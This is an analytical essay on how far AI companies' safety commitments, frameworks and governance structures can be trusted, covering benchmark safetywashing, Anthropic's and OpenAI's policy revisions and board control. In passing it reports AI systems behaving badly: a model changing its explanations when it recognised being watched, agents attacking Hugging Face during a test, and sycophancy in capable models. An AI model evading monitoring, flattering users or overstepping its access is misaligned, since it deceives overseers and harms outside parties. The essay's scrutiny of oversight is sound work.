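A company can withdraw a promise, unlike money it has already spent. The largest AI companies have weakened important safety commitments while their models have grown more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Patell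 and Guest suggest a stronger alternative, the "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break later.

Spence observed that a signal can be evidence of one quality and not of another. A company that spends heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting people, for example, has made a sacrifice that outsiders can check, but it has shown little about how it would handle a model that could escape human control.

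### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as reasoning and mathematics, into a capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the same models' results on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

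Scores on two safety tests rose with models' general ability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises what is morally acceptable, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation between the ability tests, about 0.68. A developer could therefore improve both safety scores just by training a bigger model. Some tests of behaviour gave the opposite result. For example, more capable models were more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred, and the correlation between ability and the safety score was −0.67.

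A safety improvement that comes with greater capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for some purposes. But competitors get much the same improvement when they scale up their own models, so the improvement is weak evidence that one developer is more careful than another. Greater capability can also add danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be able to help design weapons in ways that GPT-2 never could.

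A benchmark that doesn't simply track capability can still mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That score beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

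Three of the tests also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But a model can score well on that measure by trying and failing as well as by refusing. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. The analysis is exploratory and the models are old, but it shows that a company that chooses its own benchmark can greatly influence how safe its model looks.

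A recent OpenAI result shows how to apply the four questions. The company said that misaligned outcomes on an internal test fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Outsiders can't easily verify the improvement because OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test measured how the model used a computer, which is only partly relevant to catastrophe. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes recognised it was being watched and changed its explanations. A careless company would be less likely to publish these problems than the improvement, so publishing them is probably better evidence of care.

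### The dispute over motive

Some critics think the companies' warnings about catastrophe are hype, because a product that could end humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying and investing in. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a republished Associated Press story, thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules. The article added that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money before going public.

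Others think the warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside current dangers such as military AI, which already helps to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policies neglected everyday failures and that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

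The most common accusation in Washington is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). These companies do have a lead to protect. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were just over four months behind the best closed American models. The open-weight models are also usually cheaper. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for the companies to ask for a slower pace.

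The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three explanations. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, including most of the academics in the AI Impacts survey and two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. And he thinks frightening the public would be a foolish way to sell a product.

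His evidence from before the companies existed is good because the speakers had little to gain. It is strongest for Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, and weaker for Altman, who gave his warning only three months before proposing a new AI laboratory to Musk.

The evidence from independent experts also needs some qualification, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and several of Alexander's other examples used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. But some of them risked or gave up money for their opinions. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Their willingness to lose money is strong evidence that they believed in the danger, but it is also evidence against their former employers' claims to be managing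 it well.

Alexander shows that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell AI. He can't show why they publicise it at a particular moment or favour one remedy over another, since people can sincerely believe a warning and still time it to suit a share sale.

The critics also have commercial interests, which could explain their reassurance. Yann LeCun, the third Turing Award winner, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, favours open-weight models and sells the chips that run them. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss the warnings, it would also be enough to dismiss most of the replies.

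The market evidence is mixed on whether warnings are simply good advertising. In September, four leading companies endorsed a possible pause, and global share prices then dipped, according to Olson. That dip is hard to reconcile with the advertising explanation. Yet Anthropic's record share sale two months later suggests that the warnings didn't frighten off its own investors.

A request for regulation does not prove that a company is careful or that it is seeking regulatory capture. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a law requiring a minimum investment in safety makes the product safer and earns both companies more. Each would invest more in safety if it could count on the other to do the same, and the law commits them both. A purely selfish company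 might therefore ask for strict rules. In other cases, a weak rule on the company that adapts the system leads the original builder to cut its investment, and the product becomes less safe. To test for capture, a reader has to look at whom the proposed law would bind and what it would cost each company.

The argument that warnings about extinction distract from military AI doesn't depend on whether the speaker believes them. But a person can worry about both, and Shoker and Khlaaf object more to the companies' priorities than to the evidence for catastrophe.

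Several of the people most suspicious of the companies accept that the companies are sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks their views are "very genuinely held" but warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. The technology investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere, and that his proposals would also be good for his business. Mixed motives fit the evidence better than a conspiracy or pure altruism.

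### Who trusts the developers?

Olson's report on the reaction to the proposed pause describes distrust among officials in the Trump administration, business executives and supporters of open models. They feared that new rules would give frontier companies too much power. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," Baker wrote. These are the views of influential people and don't measure public trust in developers. The Pew poll on the pace of AI doesn't either, because a person could trust Anthropic and still want it to slow down.

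The distrust extends to the people who might check the companies' claims. Olson notes that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that some accept free use of the companies' models. Anthropic has suggested METR as an outside evaluator, but sceptics object to financial and personal ties between the two. Such ties make a favourable verdict less convincing to anyone who already distrusts the company, though they don't prove that the evaluator is biased. Few people without connections to the industry have the skills to do the work.

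The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Axios reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute is an advocacy group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so its grades depend on its own view of what developers should do as well as on the companies' conduct.

### Why sincerity is not enough

A developer that really wants to build AGI safely could still be incompetent. For example, good intentions didn't secure one of OpenAI's own tests, during which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

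A developer could also deceive itself. A person who has spent years building a company, and whose wealth and standing depend on it, may honestly conclude that each new model is safe enough to release. This is harder to detect than lying because there is no private admission to find. It helps if the developer names in advance the results that would stop a project, because a bad result is harder to explain away once it has promised to act on it.

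Competition can also lead a sincere developer to drop its commitments. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes part of the pressure to the fact that many of AI's harms fall on people outside the company, which gives the company less reason to spend money preventing them. It also found little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

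Finally, the sincere people may not stay in charge. Investors, a board or a government could replace them, or power could change what they want. Patell and Guest warn that rivals may doubt a country's good intentions for this reason. A founder's character in 2021 is similarly weak evidence about who will control AGI and what they will do with it.

Several small doubts about a developer can combine into a large one. Suppose a voter is 90 per cent sure that a developer is sincere. She gives it an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four other conditions: being competent, judging its own work honestly, withstanding competition, and keeping the same people and aims. Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 37 per cent. Proof that the developer is sincere would raise it only to 41 per cent.

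## Checking written safety commitments

A written commitment gives outsiders something to compare with a company's later conduct. Readers can judge how far it binds the company by checking what triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, who outside the company can verify this, and how the company can change the text.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to AGI. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promised action is clear and would be a huge sacrifice. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, no outsider has to verify either judgement, and the charter sets no procedure for changing the clause.

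The condition in OpenAI's charter for helping a competitor may already have been met. If OpenAI had shared Amodei's January 2026 view that powerful AI could be only a year or two away, and had considered Anthropic careful, the charter would have required it to help Anthropic. The two companies are still competing. OpenAI could reply that it doubts Amodei's timeline or Anthropic's values, and no outsider could prove that it had broken its commitment.

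### Five safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are longer than the charter clause, but the same questions apply. The Anthropic text in the table took effect in July 2026, and the other four date from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so readers may want to check for newer versions.

| Framework | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Who verifies | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
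| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons, or AI research that doubles the pace of progress | Listed safeguards and reports; a delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust too, if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | An outside reviewer, for reports on the most capable models | The board approves changes after consulting the trust |
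| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Outside testers, when OpenAI thinks it worthwhile and feasible | The internal group recommends changes and leaders decide |
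| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A response plan, and a written safety case before wide release | Google's internal governance bodies | Outside experts, at Google's discretion | Google revises it |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model that would help significantly with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack (High), or uniquely enable one (Critical) | No release at High until Meta reduces the risk; stop development at Critical | Senior managers | Outside experts, at Meta's discretion | Meta revises it |
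| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Poor scores on named tests of honesty and of refusal to help with weapons | Better safeguards before release | Staff responsible for each risk | Mainly xAI itself | xAI revises it |

Every company in the table decides for itself whether a trigger has occurred. Meta promises the strongest action but limits the accompanying security measures to what is "commercially practicable". xAI's triggers are the easiest to check because they are test scores, but its standard for honesty is so low that a model could answer dishonestly 49 per cent of the time on the company's chosen test and still pass.

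### How Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model became capable enough to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would have to wait, whatever its rivals did.

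The company loosened parts of the policy several times before dropping that rule. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had previously triggered stricter safeguards, now triggered only further investigation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a history of the changes, explains that three-month deadlines had forced teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

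Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page about the policy, where it admitted in October 2024 to breaking some of the original rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were small, and a careless company would have had little reason to disclose them.

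The October 2024 version also had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The promise to wait was therefore already conditional, though few readers would have learned this from the summary at the front.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

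Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. An earlier version had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The contents page of Version 3.0 does not list that section and instead lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

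It mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds that Anthropic also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

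Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Mowshowitz criticized the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his blog, thezvi. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that withdrawing it made future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. In a second post, he described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

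The critics have the better case that this was a broken promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, and a promise to pause alone has a purpose only if others might not pause. A company may be right to withdraw a promise it was wrong to make, but outsiders should then expect it to withdraw other promises when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's argument better supports laws that bind everyone, which the company also says it wants.

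Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, an extremely capable model and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The other is when all the developers of such models can make strong arguments that their risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their protections. Anthropic expects a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and neither promise covers that. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to do so, but this isn't a commitment, since any company is free to pause.

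If the risks posed by rivals play a major part in Anthropic's decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it did to encourage regulation. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to use the exception without others noticing.

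### When a rival's carelessness is an excuse

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly makes some of its measures depend on whether other developers adopt them.

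These exceptions are most reasonable for misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a person blocked by OpenAI's filters can use that model instead. Stricter filters at OpenAI would then prevent few attacks but still inconvenience honest researchers.

They make much less sense for loss of control, because one company's escaped AI doesn't make another's harmless. Suppose a careless rival has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its system and OpenAI has a 1 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own chance is 4 per cent, it is still more careful than the rival, but the combined risk rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or about 9 per cent.

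A strict reading of OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. An outside body could make the exception safer by confirming that the rival's model is as dangerous as OpenAI claims and that people could create the same risk with either model. Anthropic's policy also needs to distinguish this kind of risk from others, because its argument about careless rivals covers every kind of catastrophe.

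### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the one most closely connected to recursive self-improvement. The way it disclosed this is a good test of how the new policy works.

The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

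Doubling the pace means achieving two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Two normal years have the effect of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which developers would achieve in one year at double the pace.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR saw an unredacted copy, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would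 mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

Nobody can measure the pace accurately enough for such a small difference to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated in its broader study that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the study that it had now been crossed. When the evidence is this uncertain, who decides whether the trigger has been met matters as much as how the trigger is worded.

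Anthropic disclosed its decision in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, but it didn't specify in the filing which models, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The day before, it had said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on expected progress across several models.

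Using forecasts is sensible here because by the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on an expectation instead of waiting for proof. But METR couldn't publish some of the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic redacted them, so readers can't check much of the evidence for the verdict.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for misalignment, and keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or other AI systems. It also promises risk reports that at least one independent expert will review. The recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer would have to make a strong argument that neither its own staff, including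 the chief executive, nor even attackers backed by a leading state could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe.

As part of its plan, Anthropic set a goal in February to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, which makes it a better commitment than most, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

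UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is also considering revising the policy to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November the company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

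### Promises kept and broken

Some earlier promises are old enough to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible, Superalignment, in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

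The wording made the promise hard to enforce. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the full amount promised would be 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also set no yearly minimum, so it could give the team very little in the first year without technically breaking a four-year promise. But people joined the team because of that promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, which makes it hard to interpret the wording generously. A useful version would have stated the number of chip-hours due each quarter and let an auditor count them.

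The same month that OpenAI made this promise, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what new models could do. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

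A company that scored zero may have protected its models well without describing how. OpenAI's high score doesn't show that it keeps its promises in general, since the scoring didn't cover the Superalignment promise. The study's clearest finding is that most of the companies gave the public too little information to tell whether they had done what they agreed to do.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, including some from companies that had joined later, so several of the original signatories had missed the deadline.

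xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It covered future models that the company hadn't yet begun to develop, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. It published both the framework and a report on the model in August.

Google published its framework on time but was late in publishing evidence that it was following the framework. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, released a short safety document about three weeks later, and added more detail after that. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. Google described the March release as experimental, which is a weak defence because a release that the public can use exposes people to the same risks whatever the company calls it.

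On a plain reading, Anthropic's Version 3.0 also conflicts with the company's commitment in Seoul. Anthropic promised there not to develop a model whose risks exceed its own limits, with no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI's exception raises the same problem, though it lets the company change its required safeguards and doesn't directly permit unacceptable risks.

Anthropic kept a smaller promise in the same month it released Version 3.0. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold that would have required one. The promise was useful because Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that a new model had crossed that threshold, and the promise required a report either way. Writing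 a report was also much less burdensome than pausing.

### The document Anthropic wrote for California

Promises become easier to enforce when a law requires a company to follow them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves much of the content to the companies, so the rules a developer must follow are largely ones it chose.

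This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic says this is partly because the policy and the law use "catastrophic risk" differently. The policy uses the term in its ordinary sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. SB 53 sets a specific threshold, which includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

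Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, objected that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative to its own policy. He said the compliance document had no binding provisions on a developer's use of models inside the company. According to thezvi, Amodei defended both the document and the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

A reasonable argument for having two documents is that Anthropic would stop publishing ambitious research goals if the state could fine it for missing them. A legal document should contain duties a company is sure it can perform, while a voluntary one can include goals it might miss.

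But Calvin's objection concerns one of the most dangerous uses of AI. Companies use models internally to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but doesn't set a standard for them to meet. If Anthropic's enforceable promises here are weak, the public is relying on the policy that the company can rewrite.

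Anthropic could meet most of this objection without merging the documents by publishing a list of every point on which the compliance framework requires less than its voluntary policy, with a reason for each. A reader could then see which safeguards the state can enforce and which depend on the company's good faith. Lawmakers could make every developer publish such a list, or set minimum duties for internal use so that companies couldn't choose their own.

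### Changing a policy without escaping it

Companies need to revise their policies, because keeping a bad test just to look consistent would make them less safe. Researchers in 2023 didn't know which tests would reveal dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's early schedule led to hurried work. The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

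A company is most tempted to revise a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before applying it in May 2025. On 8 July 2026, it specified that it would not count the research threshold as met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after that change.

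Anthropic had a sensible reason for the July change. The threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress isn't runaway improvement, even if AI is helping to maintain it. Nothing shows that the company made either change to escape an obligation, but outsiders can't rule that out, because the people the old rule would have constrained also proposed the new one.

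Anthropic's present procedure deals with only part of this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect and records what has changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on recent changes to the policy. These steps make revisions visible but give outsiders no time to object before the revisions take effect.

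Under a better procedure, a company could tighten a rule immediately, but would have to announce a looser one 90 days in advance and couldn't apply it to a model already in training. People with no financial interest in the company would have to approve the looser rule, and an outside reviewer would state publicly whether the old rule would have required the company to do anything that the new one doesn't. If a test turned out to be faulty, the company could suspend it for 30 days while writing a replacement, provided it announced the suspension immediately.

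Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 to the original standard or delay it. If it had announced Version 3.0 on 24 February, the old promise to pause would have lasted until 25 May. Employees who had joined because of that promise could have argued against the change or resigned before it took effect, and lawmakers would have had three months' notice that the promise was ending.

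Because the procedure makes promises hard to weaken, a company may make weaker ones to begin with, as Calvin says Anthropic did for California. The 90-day delay should therefore cover only the main obligations, such as when to stop training and who must approve a release. Technical details, such as which test measures a model's knowledge of viruses, could change faster if a reviewer agrees.

A company can adopt these rules without a new law. But its leaders can still escape them if they can rewrite the procedure or replace the people who have to approve a change.

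## Checking who can overrule the company's leaders

A company's structure can prevent its chief executive from releasing a dangerous model only if someone the executive doesn't control learns of the danger before the release, has the power to stop it, and keeps that power after using it. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but most of the directors who dismissed him had lost their seats within five days.

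### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit's board controlled. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Few technology companies have had a board with so much legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

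On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, even to the company's staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without staff, computers and money. Microsoft supplied most of the computers and much of the money, and within three days of the dismissal it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. If they had all gone to Microsoft, Altman could have continued the same work without a non-profit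 overseeing him, and the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees also had money at stake. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. But they were also loyal to Altman and angry that the board wouldn't explain itself, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered.

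The directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, and not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's published summary of an investigation that the law firm WilmerHale later conducted for the new board. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Staff might have been more willing to support a board that showed them evidence of a dangerous model.

The old board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. ChatGPT didn't cause a catastrophe, but a board can't block a dangerous release if it only learns about it afterward.

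### OpenAI after its recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalisation, which removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

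The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release that would otherwise be allowed. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

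This is a clear improvement on 2023 in one respect. The committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone, and employees are much less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a popular chief executive. The attorneys general can also enforce the conditions from outside the company.

But the foundation is not a very independent supervisor, because most of its directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors were not on the company's board. The committee also depends on managers to tell it what a model can do. The attorneys general are entitled to hear about changes in governance, but not about every alarming test result. OpenAI could strengthen its case by saying whether the committee has ever halted a release that Altman wanted.

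Musk's lawsuit tested whether a founder and donor could hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The verdict came more than two years after Musk first sued, so a donor's lawsuit is too slow to stop a release.

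### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its share offering, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

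This duty gives directors considerable freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story republished by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

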